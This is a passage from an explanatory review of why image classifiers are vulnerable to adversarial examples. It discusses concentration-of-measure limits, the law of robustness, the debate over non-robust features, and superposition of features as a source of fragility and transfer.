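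Ordinary networks still became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained networks behaved roughly as the theorem predicts. The extra fragility must come from training, because the limit set by the data is the same at every size. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). Networks were far more fragile on CIFAR-10, even after adversarial training. The researchers suspected that the limit is lower for CIFAR-10 because its images are more varied and spread over more of the cube.

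The theorem also guarantees almost nothing at the per-pixel budgets that most experiments use. For ε = 4/255, its lower bound on the probability is negative, and the researchers found that a much stronger general guarantee is impossible in the ℓ∞ norm. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget.

### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

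People give photographs the same labels after changes this small, so a robust classifier for photographs seems to exist already. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier requires at least one class to lie almost entirely in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If every class lies in such a region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier must exist. Pal and colleagues call this packing "concentration", but it is different from concentration of measure. Such packing makes U so large that the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing.

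Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the packing by fitting a box around the images of each class. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values per image. For food pictures of 96 × 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.27, and it was higher for larger pictures. At 2.27, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only if each value could change by about 85% of the brightness range. The volumes are rough, because the researchers had only 500 original pictures of each dish and made the rest by flipping, cropping and otherwise editing them. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to guarantee adversarial examples with realistic perturbations.

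The classes are also well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared every CIFAR-10 training image with the training images of other classes. Even the closest pair differed by 0.21 of the brightness range in at least one pixel value, while attacks are usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031. For a subset of ImageNet, the smallest difference was 0.18, compared with an attack limit of 0.005, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

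Such a gap makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and the classifier gives each picture the label of the nearest class. If a picture from one class is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual limit on changes.

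This classifier requires the full set of images in each class, including those nobody has photographed. With only a training set, it gives each image the label of the nearest training image, and the proof no longer applies to new images. Yang and colleagues showed that the labels don't conflict at these distances, which is a much weaker result than showing how to learn a robust classifier.

A more direct test is to measure concentration in the images themselves. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for sets of images that grow as little as possible when expanded to include every image within reach, where each pixel value may change by up to ε. Such a set represents the errors of a hypothetical classifier whose mistakes lie close to as few other images as possible. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they found a set containing 14% of the images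 that grew to 29%. An adversarially trained network with an ordinary error rate of 13% mislabelled 53% of the images under attack, so concentration could not explain all of the errors that the attack caused.

Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces and found sets that grew far less. At the same budget, a set with 5.2% of the CIFAR-10 images grew to only 6.3%, whereas the earlier method's best set of similar size had grown to 18%. They checked their method on artificial Gaussian data, where it returned 26.4% against a true value of 25.95%. On CIFAR-10, concentration therefore makes at most about one percentage point of added error unavoidable, while attacks on real networks add tens of points.

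These sets of errors are hypothetical, and perhaps no training procedure could produce a classifier that errs only there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the search more realistic by accounting for how much people disagree about each image's label, and argues that this gives a more accurate limit.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

High-dimensional geometry may also limit robustness through the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many adjustable parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of distance between two inputs. For n training examples with d values each, and a model with p parameters, they proved that a fit closer than the noise in the labels should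 allow requires

Lipschitz constant ≥ c · √(nd/p)

where c depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. To keep it from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn. Concentration of measure makes its output almost constant over most inputs, so the chance that it fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

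Bubeck and Sellke applied this to ImageNet in a calculation they call "highly speculative". They assumed the images vary in far fewer ways than the number of pixel values in each image suggests, and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers were training for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

The law doesn't guarantee that a model of that size will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth fit with about nd parameters that puts a small bump around each training example and returns zero far from all of them. Such a fit would be useless for labelling new photographs. The law relates the training error to the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, whereas robust accuracy depends on the slopes near new images. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

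The result also assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs either concentrate or form a mixture of groups that each concentrate. Because mixtures qualify, the weak concentration that Prescott and colleagues measured across CIFAR-10 doesn't refute the result. Without the assumption about inputs, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a lower bound of only √(n/p), which leaves open the possibility that about n parameters are enough.

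Work in 2026 has mostly extended the law to more models and more kinds of data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, again with a threshold of about nd parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that a weaker form of concentration gives the same threshold if the model isn't too complex for the number of examples. Whether any of these theorems apply to photographs remains an open question.

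### What dimension leaves to learning

In a high-dimensional space, a classifier can be right almost everywhere and still have an error close to nearly every point. For photographs, however, the measured limits on robustness are far too loose to explain the failures. The failures must therefore depend mostly on which of the many accurate classifiers training produces.

The squaring network on the spheres shows how training can select a fragile classifier. Its decision boundary is a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it makes no errors if every axis is between 1 and 1.3 long. After training on a million points, more than 300 axes were outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. The deviations cancel in the network's sum for a typical point, so errors occur only at points aligned with the wrong axes. With more dimensions, many more combinations of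 wrong axes still give almost perfect accuracy.

The researchers also started the network from a perfect boundary and continued ordinary training, and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss had fallen further, but the worst-case loss had risen, which the training procedure did not penalise.

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the training examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) demonstrates this with a family of artificial problems in which one input value always determines the label. A simple linear classifier learns to use that value and gets every new example right, but a small change to the value flips its answer. Every problem in the family also has a robust classifier, but it has to rely on the other values, and the rule connecting them to the label can be too arbitrary to infer from the training examples.

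## Patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people do not see

Photographs may contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse, like the input value that revealed the label in those artificial problems. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such patterns are common in standard image collections and that networks are fragile because they rely on them. On this account, the altered panda gets the label "gibbon" because the perturbation adds faint patterns that occur more often in photographs of gibbons. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and fur over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

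### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to classification with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature could measure how furry a picture looks or how strong a fine checkerboard pattern is.

A feature is useful if it tends to be positive for pictures labelled +1 and negative for pictures labelled −1. In symbols, with E for the average over the data,

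E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if this still holds after the most damaging change δ in the permitted set Δ:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but has a negative average in the second formula. It predicts the label on ordinary pictures but points to the wrong label under attack.

A small example shows why training would use such a feature. Suppose a picture has only two values, A and B. For label +1, A averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and B averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For label −1, the averages are −1 and −0.05, and the standard deviations are the same. Either value alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, and each has a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can move each value by up to 0.1, A's usefulness falls to 0.64 and B's to −0.71.

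The most accurate classifier gives B twenty times the weight of A, because B varies so little. It is right 92% of the time on ordinary data and 47% under attack. A classifier that ignores B is right 84% of the time on ordinary data and 82% under attack. Training only for accuracy on ordinary data therefore favours the fragile classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem, in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The one that limits the attacker's changes weights all directions equally, while the one the best classifier uses gives the most weight to directions in which the data vary little.

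Tanay and Griffin regarded a large weight on such a low-variance pattern as overfitting. In the example above, however, the weight is correct because B also predicts the labels of new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether real images contain patterns like B.

### Removing the non-robust features

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so the researchers used an adversarially trained, or robust, network to select them. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took another training image at random and altered it until the robust network's last internal layer produced a similar output to the one it produced for x. They then gave the altered image x's label. The features that the robust network uses should still predict this label, but the other features should not, because they come from the randomly chosen image.

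They built a control set the same way, but with an ordinary network. Then they trained new networks on each set, without attacks during training, and tested them on the original test images. The attack budgets in the table are Euclidean distances.

| Training method and images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
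| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller perturbation limit. Ordinary training can therefore produce a partly robust network, and fragility comes partly from the data.

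The gain shrinks under harder tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, and measured a robust accuracy of about 12% at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The paper concluded that the data can't be the only source of the vulnerability.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Against perturbations of size 3/255, the network trained on the filtered images reached 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it reached only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They explain this by saying that non-robust features come back. When they used the new network to build another set of images, the results looked like those built with an ordinary network. A training set can therefore contain robust features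 without forcing a new network to compute them robustly.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment leaves only non-robust features to learn from. It perturbs a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network labels it "frog", then puts the picture into a new training set with the label "frog". It does the same for the other training images. Each perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly.

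Ilyas and colleagues made two such sets. In one, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they used the next category on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". They trained a network from scratch on each set and tested it on untouched images with correct labels.

To a person, the shifted set looks consistently mislabelled. Someone who learned the category names from it would call every dog a frog and every frog a horse, and would get every test image wrong. The network trained on it labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, and the one trained on random labels reached 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the figures were 64.4% for the shifted labels and 87.9% for the random ones.

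In the shifted training set, every picture that looked like a frog had the label "horse", and the label "frog" appeared only on pictures of dogs with a faint perturbation added. A network that had learned from the visible animals would therefore label an unaltered test photograph of a frog "horse". Across the whole test set, the network gave only 16.2% of the images the label that training had paired with their visible content, and it gave 43.7% the correct label. The perturbations must have added something to the dog pictures that also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs.

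This is hard to explain if perturbations exploit only accidental quirks of the network they were made for. A second network could learn to associate such a quirk with the label "frog", but that wouldn't help it recognise real frogs.

Relabelling alone doesn't produce the effect. When the researchers computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, whose labels are hard to change with perturbations of the allowed size, the new network classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the shifted label. The original result also held on a newly collected test set, where accuracy was 44% with shifted training labels and 55% with random ones. Crawford and colleagues later obtained 33.4% and 62.0% on the standard test set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a competing explanation based on superposition, the overlap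 of features inside a network.

### Why perturbations would transfer

If the faint patterns are in the photographs themselves, networks trained separately on similar photographs may all learn to use them. A perturbation that changes such a pattern should then affect all of these networks. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw perturbations transfer between networks that had no training images in common.

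Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on the set with shifted labels, which they had built using ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained in the ordinary way, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the shifted set. This is the relation we would expect if the account is right, though five designs are a small sample.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made against adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made against ordinary ones, especially to other adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training might have been expected to reduce transfer, because it discourages non-robust features. The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained networks share features that are more meaningful to people, so an attack on those features in one network also works on others.

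*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which regions of the input different networks were sensitive to. The similarity was consistently positive among robust networks but near zero among ordinary ones. This means that shared non-robust features can't be the whole explanation of transfer, but it doesn't refute the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because two networks could respond to the same kind of pattern in different places.

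### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no pattern from which another network can learn. He trained one CIFAR-10 network to attack and ten others of the same design. He then searched for a change that minimised

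L(f, x, target label) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label. A pattern that really predicts the target label should push all the networks towards that label, so the search avoids such patterns.

At 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but they moved a newly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD attacks, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations. The new network gave the correct label for 2.5% of the test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, as a person would.

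His comparison run with ordinary PGD was also less favourable to the original claim. At the same ℓ∞ budget, the new network classified 23.7% of images correctly, well above chance, but gave the shifted label for 40.4%. So whether a network relies more on the invisible patterns or the visible content depends on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no fragile pattern. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can keep its labels the same under changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a deep network until it had memorised almost all of the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change the label it gave nearly every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

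In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing the accidental flaws would still leave the useful but fragile patterns. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since his perturbations do not transfer and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images.

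Crawford and colleagues estimated how often a successful perturbation mostly exploits a flaw of the attacked network alone. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. They counted a perturbation in this group if the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between unperturbed images with the two labels involved. On CIFAR-10, this applied to 39.6% of successful perturbations at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual benchmark limit. Flaws of a single network therefore matter most when perturbations are very small.

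The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It cut the share of network-specific perturbations at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the change needed to manipulate the patterns shared with the copies stayed at about three brightness steps.

### Leakage, definitions and copying

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that random labels are unrelated to the visible content of the pictures, so even a faint visible trace of a frog in the perturbation could help the network learn the label "frog". Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images, using only ten provably robust features. It classified 23.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, so some of the 63.3% accuracy may come from robust features.

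On the set with shifted labels, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance, because the visible content in that set strongly indicates a wrong label and a faint trace can't outweigh it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted set for this reason, and Goh agreed that it is more reliable. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

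Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the experiment on five medical image collections, but only with random labels. Their networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a two-class pneumonia task. Leakage may also explain part of these results.

Mouton and colleagues also found that the patterns are useful only under narrow conditions. When images were blurred, noisy, compressed or similarly distorted, the accuracy of networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on four of the five collections. On a collection called OctMNIST, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 83% to 28%, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 73% to 61%.

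*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) questioned the definition of these features. A feature can combine a robust, useful part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. The definition would class this mixture as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that such mixtures can't explain the result with shifted labels. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to link the robust part to the wrong label, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the definition would suggest.

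Eric Wallace proposed in the same discussion that the second network copies the first, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect also appears between networks of different designs, so the second can't be copying weights. It can only pick up features that the first one used, and these must be predictive for the second network to succeed on unmodified images. Both sides agree that information passes from the first network to the second, but they disagree about whether this makes the result less interesting.

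### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns are useful outside supervised training, in which every image has a label. They tried three methods that learn from unlabelled images: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar internal descriptions; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal activity and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images.

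On CIFAR-10, images containing only robust features scored at least 0.79 under all four kinds of training, while those containing only non-robust features scored as low as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.65 under supervised training but only 0.14 with a diffusion model. Non-robust patterns taken from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to supervised training, where they gave 19% accuracy, compared with 60% under contrastive learning.

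Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but badly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, not "real" features.

That conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful" than the original definition, which requires only a correlation with the label. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them, so the network's failure to learn the pattern doesn't show that the photographs lack it. Engstrom and colleagues had also allowed that some useful features might be learnable only by certain networks. Still, the result limits the original claim, because a pattern in the data becomes a weakness only if the training method makes the network use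 it.

Non-robust features can be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many such features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These parts predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

### Texture and fine detail

Networks can also rely on cues that people see but wouldn't use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos et al. (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 chose "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. People shown such images mostly go by the shape.

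The same network design learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on pictures with altered textures. The preference for texture therefore comes at least partly from the training images, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for non-robust features. But texture isn't a non-robust feature in their sense, because anyone would notice if fur were replaced with elephant skin.

The high-frequency part of an image is its fine detail, the rapid changes from one pixel to the next. It can look meaningless on its own, but in the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer presented networks that had learned to classify images from it alone. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as another case of networks learning from data in which people see nothing useful.

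These findings about texture and fine detail date from 2018 and 2019 and shouldn't be read as measurements of current systems. The relabelling result has held up in 2026, but Crawford and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues used convolutional networks and small images. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for higher-resolution images and for vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, but they tested neither.

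### Real regularities or artefacts of processing

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some non-robust features may be artefacts, a possibility missing from the debate over whether such features are noise or real patterns. Artefacts are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare. Another example is the Doppler effect, which makes the horn of a passing train seem to change pitch. Someone who didn't know the cause would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed, but forecasters who understand it use the same effect to measure the speed of approaching weather.

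An artefact can therefore predict labels and still mislead. The main evidence from the relabelling experiment is above-chance accuracy on new photographs. That accuracy rules out pure noise, but it could come from either an artefact or a regularity in the animals themselves.

Buckner also took seriously the possibility that some of the patterns are real but beyond human perception. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. These contrasts are real and may matter to the bird's mate. Similarly, a network might pick up regularities in proteins or photographs that no person could notice.

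He suggested telling the cases apart with a method from the social sciences, in which researchers study the same data with many different methods and give more credit to patterns that keep appearing. The existing evidence is mixed by this test. Non-robust features appear across network designs and random starting weights, which suggests they are not a quirk of any one network. But Li and colleagues found that they largely disappear when the kind of training changes, as one would expect if they were an artefact of supervised learning.

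Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that people do not see, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation of the label "frog" based only on the animal's shape and colour would leave out patterns that helped to produce the label. Including those patterns would make the explanation more accurate, but a person couldn't use it to predict how the network will label the next photograph.

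## How features that share directions inside the network make its labels fragile

A network can also respond to a sensible feature, such as fur, and still mismeasure how much of it a picture contains. A layer often represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features share those numbers, and changing some features alters the readings of others. Researchers call this superposition. If superposition causes adversarial examples, the small change to the image that makes a network label a panda "gibbon" need not contain any pattern typical of gibbons.

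### Features as directions

Let h be the list of numbers that a layer produces for one picture. In the usual model, each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ, which is a list of the same length as h, and an activation aᵢ, which gives how strongly the feature is present. The layer's activity is the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has a length of 1, the reading is

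vⱼ · h = aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ))

The first term is feature j's own activation. Each remaining term is interference from another feature, equal to that feature's activation times its overlap with feature j. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A layer of n numbers has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. This is common in image classifiers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a layer of 512 numbers.

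A network can represent far more features if their directions overlap slightly, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

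In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions by −0.81. If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so only the two neighbouring features get a false positive reading. The network can reduce these false readings by subtracting a constant before the ReLU.

### Why training leaves the overlaps in place

Suppose a picture lacks a target feature, and 400 other features each overlap the target's direction by 0.1. An ordinary picture activates only a few of those 400. Three features with an activation of 1 would add 0.3 to the target's reading, and a network that subtracts 0.3 before the ReLU would correctly output zero. Removing the overlaps would barely help on such pictures, and the network would have to represent fewer features to do it.

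Now raise each of the 400 features by 0.05. If we measure the change in the feature values themselves, as the toy models do, its length is

√(400 × 0.05²) = 1

and the target's reading rises by

400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2

After the subtraction, the reading is 1.7, as if the target feature were strongly present. Raising the target feature by 1, a change of the same length, would have raised the reading by only 1. If each of the 400 features moved up or down at random, the reading would typically change by about 0.1, and the subtraction would remove that change. The arithmetic is the same as for pixels, with features in place of pixel values and overlaps in place of slopes.

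More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because when features are rare, sharing directions can be the best solution even with unlimited data, as Elhage and colleagues note. They tested networks against an attacker who could change the input by up to 10% of its average length. Vulnerability more than tripled as the features came to share directions, which they call superposition, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much this explains in real networks, because there are other good explanations of adversarial examples that don't need superposition.

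### Changing superposition and robustness in a toy network

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes the fragility or merely accompanies it. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then rebuilds the 100 values:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights with 20 rows and 100 columns. Each column is one feature's direction, so the table WᵀW lists the overlap between every pair of features. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so dividing the sum of all the squared weights by 20 gives the number of stored features per unit.

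Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition. They trained 30 networks on data ranging from features that were always present to features present 10% of the time, because networks store more features when the features are rarer. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where the features had settled into opposite pairs. In that arrangement, each feature overlaps with only one other, and the ReLU removes the negative reading. This may explain the dip, but Gorton and Lewis leave the question open.

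They then made networks more robust through adversarial training, with half of the loss coming from perturbed inputs. This lowered the number of features per unit compared with ordinary training on equally rare features. In a detailed comparison of two networks, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features, on average, as the adversarially trained one.

Making features rarer in the first experiment changed the test data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should have weakened the trend, since fewer active features leave an attacker fewer open paths through the ReLUs. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per unit, so how features overlap must matter, as well as how much.

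In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of network to connect superposition with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. He made 30 of the 100 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (values up to 0.2), and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity he tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

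The exact match makes the result look more surprising than it is. The perturbations were large enough to change a weak feature by more than four times its largest possible value, so storing such a feature could hardly help under attack. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which adversarially trained networks drop more features than ordinary ones. Non-robust features were originally defined as features that help predict a label, but no feature in this network does that, because the network only copies its input.

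### Estimating features in a real network

In a toy network the researchers choose the features, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained image classifier. A common way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a layer's activity h, it computes

z = ReLU(Ah + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

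The directions d₁ to d_D are the dictionary, and z gives how strongly each entry is active. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has numbers, eight times as many in Gorton and Lewis's experiments. Training adjusts A, b and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, so most entries stay at zero for any one picture. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy h perfectly without separating any features. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active entries. The resulting entries are estimates and may not match the features the classifier uses.

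Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four ResNet-18 networks that differed in the strength of their adversarial training on ImageNet. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. A layer with less superposition should be easier to rebuild because it has fewer features, and those features interfere less with each other. Gorton and Lewis therefore took the lower error as a sign that adversarial training had reduced superposition.

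This evidence is indirect. The error could also be lower because activity that varies along fewer directions is easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap, though Gorton and Lewis say they could think of no alternative explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested such alternatives.

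Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries each picture activated. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 for pictures perturbed with PGD, the attack that takes many small gradient steps. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features at once. But pictures perturbed with FGSM, the one-step method, averaged only 128, so not every attack causes the increase.

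### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps also determine which perturbation works. They built an artificial task in which the input lists evidence for k classes and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through m numbers before computing the k logits. Because a rule defines the correct label, the researchers could recompute it after every perturbation and count only the attacks that left it unchanged. They didn't need to keep perturbations small as a substitute for having a person judge whether the correct label had changed.

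The network first computes h = Wx and then gives class c the logit w_c · h, where w_c is that class's direction. An attacker who wants to replace the source label s with the target label t needs to raise the gap between their logits. Under a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation δ follows the gradient of that gap, so

δ is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Superposition affects this gradient. The trained networks stored the evidence for each class along roughly the same direction that they used to read it. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). If all the class directions are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to either label.

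A small example in the paper represents three classes with two numbers, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies exactly between them, an attack that changes the label from 1 to 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead points along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, the best attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every 1 it adds to the evidence for class 2. The same budget then moves the gap 41% further. Both networks compress three classes into two numbers, so the attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on the amount of compression.

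PGD found perturbations that pointed in nearly the predicted direction. Their average cosine similarity to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, was 0.97 for 6 classes represented by 2 numbers, 0.96 for 30 by 10 and 0.92 for 90 by 30. Random directions scored 0. This is mostly a check on the algebra, since PGD follows gradients and the network is linear. Shi and colleagues also point out that the attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

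### Shared overlaps and transfer

The transfer experiment is more informative. The best perturbation depends only on the dot products between the feature directions inside a network, so rotating all the directions together leaves it unchanged. Two networks with the same dot products should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations, even if their individual units look different.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled this pattern by changing how the classes were correlated in the data. When the evidence for each class varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes became active in pairs, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles, which limited the possible arrangements, and 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended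 to become active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This may explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, since both halves would have had the same correlations.

The researchers also removed the compression by giving the network as many numbers as there were classes. The network then learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the label also changed the correct answer.

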